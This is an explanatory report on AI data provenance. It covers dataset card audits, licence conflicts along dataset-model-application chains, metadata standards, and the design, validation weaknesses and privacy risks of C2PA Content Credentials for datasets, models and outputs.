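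Other results understate what the model cards contain. The tool found no intended use for any of the models. Model cards are supposed to include one, and it is unlikely that every author left it out, so the tool probably failed to extract it. According to the study, the tool's extraction methods may affect which fields appear.

Arda and colleagues checked 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly popular ones, for the information recorded in 30 Croissant fields. In October 2026 they reported that the average paper covered 19.2 of the fields. Nearly all gave a name, description and creator, and more than 90% discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected or what was missing from it. A language model annotated 500 of the papers without human checks, so the figures are approximate. In the 102 that people checked, 11.9% of the general entries and 35.6%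 of the Responsible AI entries were absent. The study counted only what was in the paper, so some of the absent information may be in the datasets' cards.

Omissions in a dataset card are the easiest failure to detect, since software can count blank fields. It is harder to tell why a field is blank. A blank personal-data field might mean that the corpus contains no personal data, or that whoever filled in the card never thought about it.

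### Errors in copying

The student copied a correct dataset but chose the wrong licence. The Initiative suggests that a common cause of such errors is that contributors assume the licence on a GitHub repository's code also covers the data. Other labels have no basis. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, although the rights holders had not granted those rights.

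Licences change again when people build models and applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and found 136,375 GitHub repositories with code that mentioned the more popular models. They parsed the code to check that it loaded a model rather than just naming one in a comment, then compared the licences at both ends of each link between datasets, models and repositories.

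They found licence conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from datasets to models and 35.5% of 362,424 links from models to GitHub repositories. In 85% of the conflicts between models and repositories, the model had a machine learning licence, which typically bans uses such as surveillance, and the repository had a permissive one. Without those cases, the conflict rate for these links would be about 5%. When the team applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover machine learning licences well, the rate was 3.2%.

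The 35.5% therefore depends on how one reads these licences. The study counts a conflict because most of the licences require applications to pass on the original terms. That is reasonable for a project that ships a copy of the model, but code that only downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs arguably does not distribute it. The law is also unsettled on whether a trained model is a derivative of its data, which decides whether a dataset's share-alike clause applies to the model. The study measures conflicts between licence labels, and a court might disagree about many of them.

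In their July 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Where the dataset had none, 88.8% of the models still had one. In the chains where all three items had licences, permissive terms carried over from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence carried over less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms carried over in 739 of 15,678 cases.

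The high figure for permissive licences is limited evidence that developers took care. In the 2025 study, about 91% of the licences on GitHub repositories were permissive, so a developer who picked a licence out of habit would usually match a permissive dataset by chance. The 2026 study also covers only models whose owners declared their training data, and nobody knows whether the other models are better or worse.

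A dataset labelled with the correct licence may still lack the licence text. The MIT, Apache and BSD licences let people redistribute a work if they include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences and found that 96.5% lacked the text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. Among models trained on datasets that had both, 27.59% kept the notice. The notice names the rights holder, so without it an auditor who doubts the label may not know whom to ask.

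### Loss when collections merge

When the company merges the student's copy with thirty other datasets, it has to describe 31 sources on one card. It can list every licence, but a bare list does not show which recordings each one covers. If two sources have different share-alike licences, there may be no single licence that satisfies both. Mahari and colleagues report that compilers often replace share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones.

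Recovering the sources later is slow. The Initiative's volunteers had to read about 500 papers to trace the original sources of the text in its 1,858 datasets. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026), a post about an Apache Software Foundation project, describes "a shrug with a bibliography" as the usual answer to questions about a model's data and licences.

The Initiative proposed a Data Provenance Card to prevent this loss. It is a structured file, similar to a bibliography, with an entry for each dataset that lists its sources, creators, licence and contents. Someone who merges two collections can join their files and keep every entry, which would be impractical with 31 datasheets in prose. The company could have kept the student's entry this way, but it would also have kept the wrong licence.

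In the July 2026 study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links in which a licensed model drew on an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, led to 243 models and 1,709 applications. Settling the terms of a few dozen or a few hundred of the most heavily used unlicensed datasets by hand would correct much of the record.

### Staleness

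A card that was accurate when written can be wrong a year later. If two speakers withdraw their consent and the university updates its page, the student's page will still describe and offer the old recordings. Licences can change too. Mahari and colleagues mention the model MPT-StoryTeller, whose developers revised its licence after release.

Each audit measured a single snapshot, so the audits cannot show how often this happens. Hugging Face records when an owner last changed a repository, and this date was available for all 554,300 datasets in the count by Wilson and colleagues. The date is weak evidence, because a recent change might be a corrected typo, and an old card may still be accurate. Comparing the dates of a copy and its original would be more useful, but software can do that only if the copy's card names the original.

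Longpre and colleagues recommend logging every edit to the metadata and who made it. An auditor could then see which licence a page displayed on the day a developer downloaded the data.

### Text written by models

Language models can now fill in documentation. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete all 30 Croissant fields for each of their papers, and 22 annotators compared its entries for 102 papers with the text. The annotators gave 9,595 ratings, marking the entry fully correct in 83.4% and partly or wholly wrong in the rest. They saw the model's answer before reading the paper's answer, which may have made them more lenient. Some of the entries marked correct were blank because there was nothing in the paper to report.

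The team then tested 24 extraction systems. The best one gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole paper in a single request, and it outperformed designs that split the work among several steps or agents. All the systems had the most trouble with long answers that draw on several parts of a paper, such as how the data was collected and annotated, and an auditor would rely heavily on those answers.

A wrong entry written by a model can do more harm than a blank one. If the student asked a model to complete the card, it might write that all speakers gave informed consent, because descriptions of speech corpora usually include such a sentence. The card would then score higher for completeness, and a reader would have less reason to contact the university. Researchers can reduce the risk by instructing the model to leave a field empty when the source lacks the information, as the Croissant team did, and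 by having the dataset's creator check the result. Marking the entries a model wrote would also help auditors decide what to check first.

### One standard or a patchwork

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 audit, argued that AI needs a unified framework for data provenance. They want it to cover every type of data, let others verify the entries, be searchable by software, accept new kinds of metadata, and preserve links to sources when people repackage data. They propose building it by joining existing systems, and they compare three of these. Common Crawl's records are accurate and cover much of the web but contain little detail. Hugging Face covers a vast number of datasets but often inaccurately. The Initiative's own records are accurate and detailed, but experts have to compile them, which limits their number.

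The most direct attempt at a common standard began with the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of 19 large companies including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer. Its standard has eight categories of metadata (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). The Alliance, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat then proposed a committee to develop it at OASIS, an international standards body. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes tagging data down to individual tables and columns, which suits company databases better than scraped web text. In May 2026 the committee approved a draft, Data Provenance Metadata 1.0, and OASIS (2026) opened it to public review, so the standard was still a draft two years after the call for a common framework. The committee's founders say that Hugging Face model cards already incorporate the Alliance's metadata, though people may not fill in the fields.

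The number of separate metadata standards is growing. Croissant has become the usual metadata format for datasets, CycloneDX and SPDX are competing formats for bills of materials, and NISO (2026) announced in October that it would develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems.

A common format would help most with merging records, because software can combine them only if their fields match. The fields also need to mean the same thing to everyone. When Croissant's annotators checked the "publisher" field, they agreed less often than chance would predict, because some expected it to name the hosting site, others the venue, and others the author's institution.

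The audits suggest, however, that format is not the main obstacle. Hugging Face already had a licence field in 2023, but it was empty for 69% of the datasets audited. The Initiative cut that share by more than half with the same kind of field, by looking at what authors had written elsewhere. Documentation takes work, and Longpre and colleagues point out that publishing it can also lead to lawsuits, so they suggest legal protection for developers who disclose their data. They also warn that a burdensome standard would favour large companies and that a poor one would create false confidence.

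Requiring documentation seems more promising than creating a new format. A conference can reject a dataset without metadata, as NeurIPS now does, and the EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. However, 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track reported trouble with submission, mainly over hosting and Croissant metadata. Requirements can also produce filler, as the placeholder descriptions show. A short list of compulsory fields that software can test would limit both problems. For a copied dataset, the best field to require is the source's identifier. If the hosting site had required one for the student's upload, software could have found the conflict between the two licences in any of these formats.

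## Signed provenance records: C2PA for datasets, models and outputs

The owner of a dataset card can edit it at any time, so even if a hosting site requires the card to name the original corpus, the owner can remove the name later. Nothing ties the card to previously downloaded files either. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for records that are harder to change. These records identify a file by its hash, carry a digital signature and are normally embedded in the file. C2PA designed them for photographs, video and other media, but it also publishes guidance on using them for datasets and AI models. In principle, an auditor could follow such records from a model's answer back to the model's training data.

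### How a Content Credential is built

"Content Credential" is the public name for a C2PA record. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, gives the example of a photograph. When someone takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software builds the record in five steps:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the location.
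2. It hashes the picture and saves the hash as a further assertion, called a hard binding.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the picture file.

The signature covers only the claim, but it protects the rest indirectly. If someone alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. Because the manifest sits inside the file it describes, the software leaves the manifest's own bytes out of that second hash.

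The claim in a manifest separates the assertions that the signer created from those that the software gathered, and C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. Information that a person types in counts as gathered. If the hosting site signed a manifest for the student's copy of the speech corpus, the site would be answerable for the hashes but not for the licence that the student chose.

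Each manifest also records whether the software created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. Earlier files used to make the new file are called its ingredients. An ingredient can be the new file's parent, a component of it (such as a picture placed on a page), or an input to a computation that produced it. If an ingredient has a manifest, the software normally copies that manifest into the new file. The file then holds a manifest for each recorded stage of its history, and the newest, called the active manifest, describes its current state.

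### How software checks a credential

Validation software finds the active manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it compares each assertion with its hash in the claim and checks the ingredients. Finally it hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding. A manifest can reach three states, each of which requires the one before.

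| State | What the software has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the specification's rules, including those for ingredients |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the manifest since the signer signed it, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate comes from an issuer on the validator's trust list |

C2PA maintains a list of trusted certificate issuers, and users can add others. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has intended the list for certificates issued to hardware and software, so a trusted certificate generally identifies the company behind a tool rather than the author of a file. If a university signed its corpus with a certificate from an issuer not on the list, the manifest would be valid, but most people's software would not show it as trusted.

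An independent service issues the time-stamp, which shows that the signature existed by a certain date. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires, which would be a problem for a dataset that people use for ten years.

The software checks ingredients recursively through the manifests stored in the file. It usually does not have the ingredient files themselves, so it can confirm that an ingredient's manifest is intact but cannot compare the ingredient with its hash. An auditor needs a copy of a dataset listed in a model's manifest to check it. If an ingredient has no manifest, the software reports "unknown provenance" and continues, and the new file's manifest can still be valid.

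C2PA's principles limit validation to checking that the assertions belong to the file, have the right form and have not been tampered with. They leave the reader to judge whether the assertions are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that even the technical checks are not yet reliable enough for journalism or legal evidence.

### Recovering a lost credential

Re-encoding a picture breaks its hard binding and may also remove the manifest. The specification therefore allows soft bindings, which identify the content rather than the exact bytes. One kind is an invisible watermark, a faint signal added to the image or sound that can carry a reference to the manifest. Another is a fingerprint, which software computes from the content without changing it, much like ISCC's similarity codes.

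To recover a credential, software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint and looks it up in a manifest repository, a database of stored manifests. This works only if somebody deposited the manifest there and the software knows which repository to query. Version 2.2 of the specification, from May 2025, added a standard interface for these lookups.

A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one. The file has changed, so it still fails the hard binding, and the specification forbids using a soft binding instead. Fingerprints can also match the wrong file, for the same reason similarity codes can.

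Still, a fingerprint that survived conversion could lead an auditor from one of the company's converted speech recordings to the university's manifest and licence. The university could add watermarks instead, but phoneticians measure fine details of sound and might not want an extra signal in their data.

### What C2PA recommends for datasets, models and outputs

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same parts to AI. The edition for version 2.3 of the specification repeats text that C2PA issued with version 1.4 in November 2023. The specification has since reached version 2.4.

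A dataset in a single file needs one manifest with one hash. For a dataset with many files, the manifest contains a collection data hash, which is a list of the files' addresses and hashes. Large datasets can use several levels of manifests. In the guidance's example, a top-level manifest lists the training, test and evaluation parts, and each part can list its files. Dataset files are mostly text or binary, with no place for a manifest, so the guidance puts the manifest in a sidecar, a separate file that gives the address of the data.

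A model's manifest lists the model type and the hashes of its files. It can also list the training data as an ingredient, with an address and a hash, and include an attestation about the software and devices the developer used.

A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the tuning dataset. So does an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a base model and cannot work without it. The guidance also suggests a manifest for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that lists the previous checkpoint and the data as ingredients. An auditor could then find where two later versions of a model diverged.

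An output's manifest marks the output as generated by a trained model. The manifest can also list the model as an ingredient and the user's prompt as an input.

The examples in the guidance look untested. The example for a model that outlines brain tumours uses a single hash for the parameters, the file describing the model's structure, and the training data. One entry uses SHA-1, which the specification forbids. The dataset example has three files, all videos. The tumour model's manifest also lists the training data as a component, but newer C2PA documents treat training data as an input. Software that searches manifests for training data would therefore have to check both components and inputs.

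### The invented example as a chain of manifests

If everyone in the Harbour Speech Corpus example followed the guidance, the chain would look like this:

| Manifest | Signer | What the hashes cover | Ingredients | Other statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original corpus | The university | Recordings and transcripts | None | Research use only |
| 2. Student's copy | The hosting site | The same files | Manifest 1, as parent | Any use with attribution (entered by the student) |
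| 3. Merged collection | The company | Recordings at the lower sampling rate | Manifest 2 and 30 other datasets | Software converted the recordings |
| 4. Base model | Its developer | Parameter files | Pretraining data | Type of model |
| 5. Fine-tuned model | The developer | New parameter files | Manifests 3 and 4 | All tuning data permit commercial use |
| 6. Answer about vowels | The developer | Text of the answer | Manifest 5 and the user's question | A trained model produced this text |

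An auditor with the answer could work back through manifests 5, 3 and 2 to the first and find that the university had forbidden commercial use. The developer's own list of ingredients is therefore enough to show that its statement in manifest 5 is false.

Manifest 6 would also help with the citation in the answer, because the developer could list the phonetics group's paper as another input if the software retrieved it when the question arrived. The listing would show that the developer recorded a retrieval, but a missing listing would be harder to interpret because the software might not record everything it retrieves. Even a complete chain could not show whether the recordings influenced the answer.

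In the first version of the example, the student omitted the DOI and would presumably have omitted a sidecar file too, so manifest 2 would not exist. The company could still list the student's copy by address and hash. Validation software would report the copy's provenance as unknown, and manifests 3, 5 and 6 would remain valid.

The specification allows manifest repositories that people can search by hash. If the university had deposited its manifest in such a repository, the auditor could also find it from the hash of any one recording, because the student copied the files exactly.

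The chain is less useful to the university, which wants to know which models were trained on its recordings. To find out, it would have to search everyone else's records, as with IsDerivedFrom entries in DOI metadata. If two speakers withdrew their consent, the university could do little more than sign a new manifest for the smaller corpus. The old manifest would stay valid because their withdrawal doesn't affect the university's certificate.

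### The 2026 AI-disclosure assertion

In July 2026 C2PA published a white paper on labelling AI-generated and AI-edited media. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a new AI-disclosure assertion, which version 2.3 of the specification lacked. It has fields for:

- the type of model (the only compulsory field)
- the model's name
- an identifier for the model, such as a web address
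- the degree of human oversight
- the scientific domain, in arXiv's subject categories

C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) presents the assertion as much more informative than a label showing only whether AI was involved. It could be, but a company can meet the requirement by entering only "diffusion", a common type of image generator. An auditor would learn most from the identifier, which would lead from a picture to the model's documentation if it were a DOI or the address of an exact version.

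None of these fields covers training data. The white paper instead suggests that developers list the dataset, with its collection data hash, as an input in each output's manifest. It says this gives a "verifiable, hash-bound association" between the output and the training corpus, but the manifest would only let someone verify which corpus the developer named, not that the model was trained on it.

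C2PA's labels may be more useful to dataset builders. The older digital source type field records whether a trained model made a file, software combined generated material with other material, or a person edited it. Manifests can also mark which part of a picture or recording AI changed. Dataset builders could use these labels to exclude generated images, and auditors could check the results, but only for files that still have their manifests.

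### Statements about permission to train

Creators can also attach a statement about whether others may train models on their work. C2PA's specification included such an assertion until version 2.0 removed it. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, then took it over. In January 2026, after a survey in an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM stands for text and data mining), C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification contains no such assertions and that the subject is out of scope.

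The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft of version 1.1, defines four uses: data mining, input to a trained model, training a generative model, and training any other kind of model. For each, the creator can enter "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". "Constrained" means permission depends on conditions, which the creator can describe in free text. A user who cannot find out the conditions must treat the entry as "notAllowed".

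The three values suit a photographer who wants to refuse all generative training, but they suit the university less well because its licence allows research and forbids commercial use. The university would have to enter "constrained" and explain the terms in the text field, which software cannot reliably interpret.

It can also be unclear who made the statement. People enter these permissions, and the specification treats what a person enters as "gathered", so a valid signature from a camera or editing program does not make the product's maker responsible for them. The Creator Assertions Working Group, hosted by the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), is developing ways to attach a creator's identity. According to DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG*, version 1.1 of the group's specifications introduces an "Identity Aggregator", an outside authority that connects an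 identifier in the credential to others that people recognise elsewhere.

The assertion is useful to an auditor because it is part of a signed and usually time-stamped record. If a developer claims to have respected creators' refusals and has kept the original files, the auditor could count how many contain "notAllowed". The auditor's software would need to recognise two sets of labels, because the open-source tools have switched from C2PA's labels to the Working Group's, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*. A low count would be hard to interpret, because the absence of the assertion does not show what a file's creator wanted.

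Almost nobody in news uses the assertion yet. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, monitors the metadata in publishers' photographs. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists only one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself, as having the assertion in its images.

### Who decides which ingredients to list

C2PA wrote its AI guidance mainly to protect against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with data, software or a finished model to make the model misbehave. The developer is the victim of such an attack, so it has good reason to list the model's ingredients accurately. An auditor who doubts the developer's account gets less assurance from the list, because the developer decides what goes on it and signs it.

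If a developer leaves a pirated book collection out of a model's list of training data, the manifest is just as valid as a complete one. The specification recommends that signers declare whether their list of actions is complete, but the guidance has no equivalent for training data. Such a declaration would still be another statement by the developer, so proving that a list is complete takes other methods.

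An accurate ingredient can also mislead, since a shared dataset hash would hide the difference between the two Olmo 3 models' training data. Because a model may need only a fraction of a dataset, the guidance suggests credentials for each partition and even for the small batches used in training, but few developers would publish records that detailed.

Later signers can also remove information. When one file becomes an ingredient of another, the software may redact some assertions in the old manifest, for instance to protect someone's privacy. It must record the redaction and may not remove the hard binding or the list of actions, but it may remove entries for ingredients. A company that fine-tunes a model could therefore redact the entries for the base model's training data, and an auditor would see that an ingredient had been removed but not what it was. The 2026 white paper also mentions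 software that prunes or summarises parts of a file's history.

### Text, scale and coverage

Most of a language model's training data is text from web pages, for which C2PA is least ready. Version 2.3 introduced a way to embed a manifest in plain text as invisible Unicode characters. Software that extracts the article from a web page may drop these characters. Even if it keeps them, any later cleaning, such as the Olmo 3 team's removal of repeated passages, breaks the hard binding. The dataset's compiler would then have to sign a new manifest for the cleaned text and list the original as its parent.

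Manifests for individual documents would also be bulky. The specification recommends initially reserving 25 kilobytes for the signature, about the size of 4,000 words of English, and many web pages contain less text than that.

A list of hashes for a whole corpus is more practical. C2PA's guidance warns that a language model's dataset may have "even trillions" of assets, but this is probably too high if each document counts as one. SHA-256 hashes for the billions of documents in the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool would take about 310 gigabytes. Even with the addresses added, the list would take a small fraction of the space the text needs. The developer could store the full list and publish a short top-level manifest that commits to it.

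Such a list would identify the documents without giving their history, because hardly any web content has a credential. C2PA has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates, and news is one of the fields it set out to serve, but in the November 2026 run of IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from major news publishers had a C2PA manifest. The share has risen from 0.09% in May, though the earliest runs covered fewer publishers.

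IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes the 15 images with manifests in the July run. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other signer. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes a picture after signing. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, publishers and delivery networks often strip embedded metadata, so some photographers may attach credentials that a web crawler never sees.

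### Whether anyone ships a model or dataset with a manifest

No major AI model or training dataset appears to come with a C2PA manifest, three years after the guidance first appeared. Some early tools for making manifests exist, including *c2pa-ml 0.1.0*, a software library that embeds them in three common model file formats (GGUF, SafeTensors and ONNX) without altering the parameters. The core specification defines no method of its own for embedding manifests in such files, according to another page of the library's documentation, *c2pa ml*. The library can also remove a manifest and restore the file's earlier bytes, so anyone who passes on a model can easily remove its provenance record.

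Developers could most easily start with fine-tuning data, which comes from far fewer sources than a pretraining corpus. The company that merged 31 speech datasets would need only 31 ingredients in its manifest. Most of them, including the student's copy, would probably have unknown provenance, but the manifest would list their addresses and hashes, which the company never recorded.

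## What a valid C2PA signature proves

If the company had signed a manifest for its merged speech collection and an auditor's software reported the manifest as valid, the auditor could conclude that somebody with a particular private key signed its statements, that nobody had changed them since, and that the files matched the hashes in the manifest. The signature covers only what the signer recorded about the collection's history, whereas C2PA defines provenance as "the facts about the history" of a piece of content.

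Software that signs files automatically has the same limit. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that a signing program on an ordinary device can record only that it received certain pixels. If someone replaces the camera sensor's pixels with generated ones, the program signs them and the signature is valid.

### Nikon's certificates

In September 2025 a photographer known as Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated picture as if it were a photograph. The certificate and signature were genuine, but the implied statement about the picture's origin was false.

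Nikon suspended its signing service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that it then promised to revoke every certificate it had issued. Neither step fully contained the problem. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension stopped new cameras from enrolling, but cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Websites that check credentials also kept accepting the pictures, because they do not look for revoked certificates by default. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Nikon cannot change that.

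Nikon revoked the test camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on one of the AI pictures as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

### The April 2026 security analysis

Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and ten colleagues made that comparison in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of the colleagues works at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, has evaluated C2PA since 2021.

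The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products. It also analysed the protocol with formal methods, in which researchers describe each party's steps mathematically and software searches for sequences in which an attacker leaves the parties disagreeing about something they should agree on.

C2PA claims two security goals, and the team argues that any provenance system also needs three more.

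| Goal | Set by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators detect tampering with the credential |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators detect changes to the file, except in regions the signer excluded |
| Timestamp agreement | Golaszewski's team | The signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | Golaszewski's team | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists give the same verdict |
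| Strong file integrity | Golaszewski's team | Validators detect any change to the file, including its other metadata |

The team concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. The test was strict, since one way around a goal was enough to fail it. Even so, if someone without a signing key alters the protected part of a picture, the picture will no longer match its signed hash.

The finding on revoked certificates is the most serious, because it undermines all five goals at once. If a signing key is stolen, revoking its certificate is the main way to warn people. The specification says a valid manifest needs an unrevoked certificate, but it makes the check optional out of concern for privacy. It allows only a protocol in which software queries one certificate at a time, so whoever answers can learn which certificate a reader is looking at. It forbids downloading the whole list of revoked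 certificates and searching it locally. Golaszewski's team argues that the list protects privacy better, which seems right because the issuer never learns which entry the reader wanted.

Somebody can replace the time-stamp on a signed file, and validators will display the new date without a warning, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. An honest time-stamping service stamps only the current time, so a replacement should make a record look newer, not older. The displayed date is therefore poor evidence of when the signer signed the file.

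C2PA also lets signers exclude some bytes of a file from the hash, so that people can later remove private details such as location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS position. The researchers changed the position in a signed photograph, and a validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. They suggest protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to authorise removals.

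Validators disagreed on other pictures too, sometimes about whether AI had made them. The researchers blame missing information, such as the version of the specification a manifest follows, and rules that leave validators too much discretion. They also found that the conformance programme sets no security requirements for validators. It relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and nobody inspects the source code.

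Finally, credentials can expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months, and lenders and broadcasters must keep some records for about two years, so a credential can fail while the record must still be kept.

### C2PA's response and later versions

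C2PA does not appear to have published a formal reply to the study, but it concedes some of the limits in its own documents. For example, it acknowledges in its security guidance that the design does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely.

According to Golaszewski's team, version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their remaining concerns. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports that with version 2.3 the conformance programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. These levels let a validator distinguish a key held in secure hardware from one held in an ordinary program.

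Security levels would help with cases like Nikon's, but they describe the signer, and several of the failures were in validators or in the format. Google's camera app held the highest level C2PA defines, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), but the location could still be changed.

### Which combinations of evidence justify confidence

Since a manifest can disappear, companies often combine it with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, the two kinds of soft binding described earlier. Young and colleagues worked out what each combination of results would justify concluding. They assumed that a company generates and signs a picture on its secure servers and keeps databases linking every watermark and fingerprint to its stored manifest.

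A manifest check can then have three results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks can have five each. Of the 75 combinations, the study treats 60 as possible. Only 20 justify high confidence, and the first two rows of this table summarize them.

| What the software finds | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest whose hash matches the file | High confidence that the file and the statements are as signed |
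| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file | The same |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | Low confidence, because somebody has probably edited the file |
| Only a fingerprint that matches a database entry | The lowest confidence, useful mainly to investigators |
| None of these | No conclusion, because the file may never have had a credential |

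These results come from reasoning about cases and don't measure how often each case occurs. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so its researchers had little reason to understate what the system can do, yet they expect sophisticated attackers such as states to defeat all three methods. They also conclude that an offline camera needs built-in secure hardware to justify high confidence. They advise validators to show the public only high-confidence results and keep weaker signals for forensic investigators.

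An accurate credential can still mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a real photograph and receives a credential that accurately records the use of AI. A site that displays only "AI-modified" would help the attacker discredit a genuine picture. The study recommends showing which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original.

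### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Validators check a manifest's signature without looking for a watermark, and watermark detectors ignore the manifest. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an image's manifest and watermark can therefore contradict each other. They generated 500 images, gave each an invisible 256-bit watermark identifying it as AI-made, and signed some copies with manifests that recorded only an edit in an ordinary program. The manifests were valid and the watermarks were detectable. C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made an image, so the omission broke no rule.

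The team counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits (75%) were correct. A picture without the watermark would match about 128 bits by chance and would practically never reach 192. A contradiction between the watermark and the manifest is therefore strong evidence that something is missing from the manifest.

The researchers signed the images with their own certificate, which a public validator would not show as trusted. The experiment shows that the two checks can disagree, but not how often trusted companies sign such images. The researchers propose running both checks and comparing the results, which correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed, cropped and screenshot-like copies. They had set up each image's history themselves, so images from the open web would be harder to classify. They knew of no company or platform that compared the two results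 in 2026.

### What platforms keep and what people see

Most people see pictures on social media platforms, which usually recompress them after upload, so the files no longer match the hash in the manifest. The blogger Goedecke points out that platforms would have to change how they process images to preserve C2PA data, and that the data can add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is a real expense at their scale.

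Young and colleagues report that platforms that do show credentials present them in very different ways, and they want C2PA to push for a common display based on research. They also argue that users should be able to download the full manifest, since a short label can't convey which edits matter. California's AI Transparency Act, as it stood when they wrote, will require large platforms from January 2027 to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it. They worry that the wording also covers unsigned metadata, which anybody can edit, so platforms might display false information more widely.

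Television has similar gaps before a file reaches the public. Nobuyoshi Kodera, in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), reports from a Tokyo conference in October that some professional cameras now sign video, but news-editing programs generally do not support credentials. One recommendation was for broadcasters to measure how many credentials survive their own production process. The same measurement would be useful to anyone who assembles datasets.

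There is less evidence about how people interpret the labels. Young and colleagues left detailed user studies to later work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises remarks by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI made it. If so, people who publish AI-generated pictures have a reason to remove the record, and platforms have a reason to keep the label inconspicuous.

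World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that people may trust content less if it has no credential. Epstein's *C2PA and media authentication* advises investigators that a missing credential shows neither that a file is authentic nor that it is fake, so it isn't a logical reason for distrust. Few news images have manifests, so a reader who distrusted all the others would distrust nearly all news photography.

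### Privacy of signers

Golaszewski's team wants stricter records, but records that reveal too much can endanger some people who sign files. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in July 2026. About thirty experts reviewed its seven scenarios, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file still contains her name.

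The scenario is invented, but it could happen without a flaw in the specification, because it depends only on a default setting and a menu that the filmmaker never opened.

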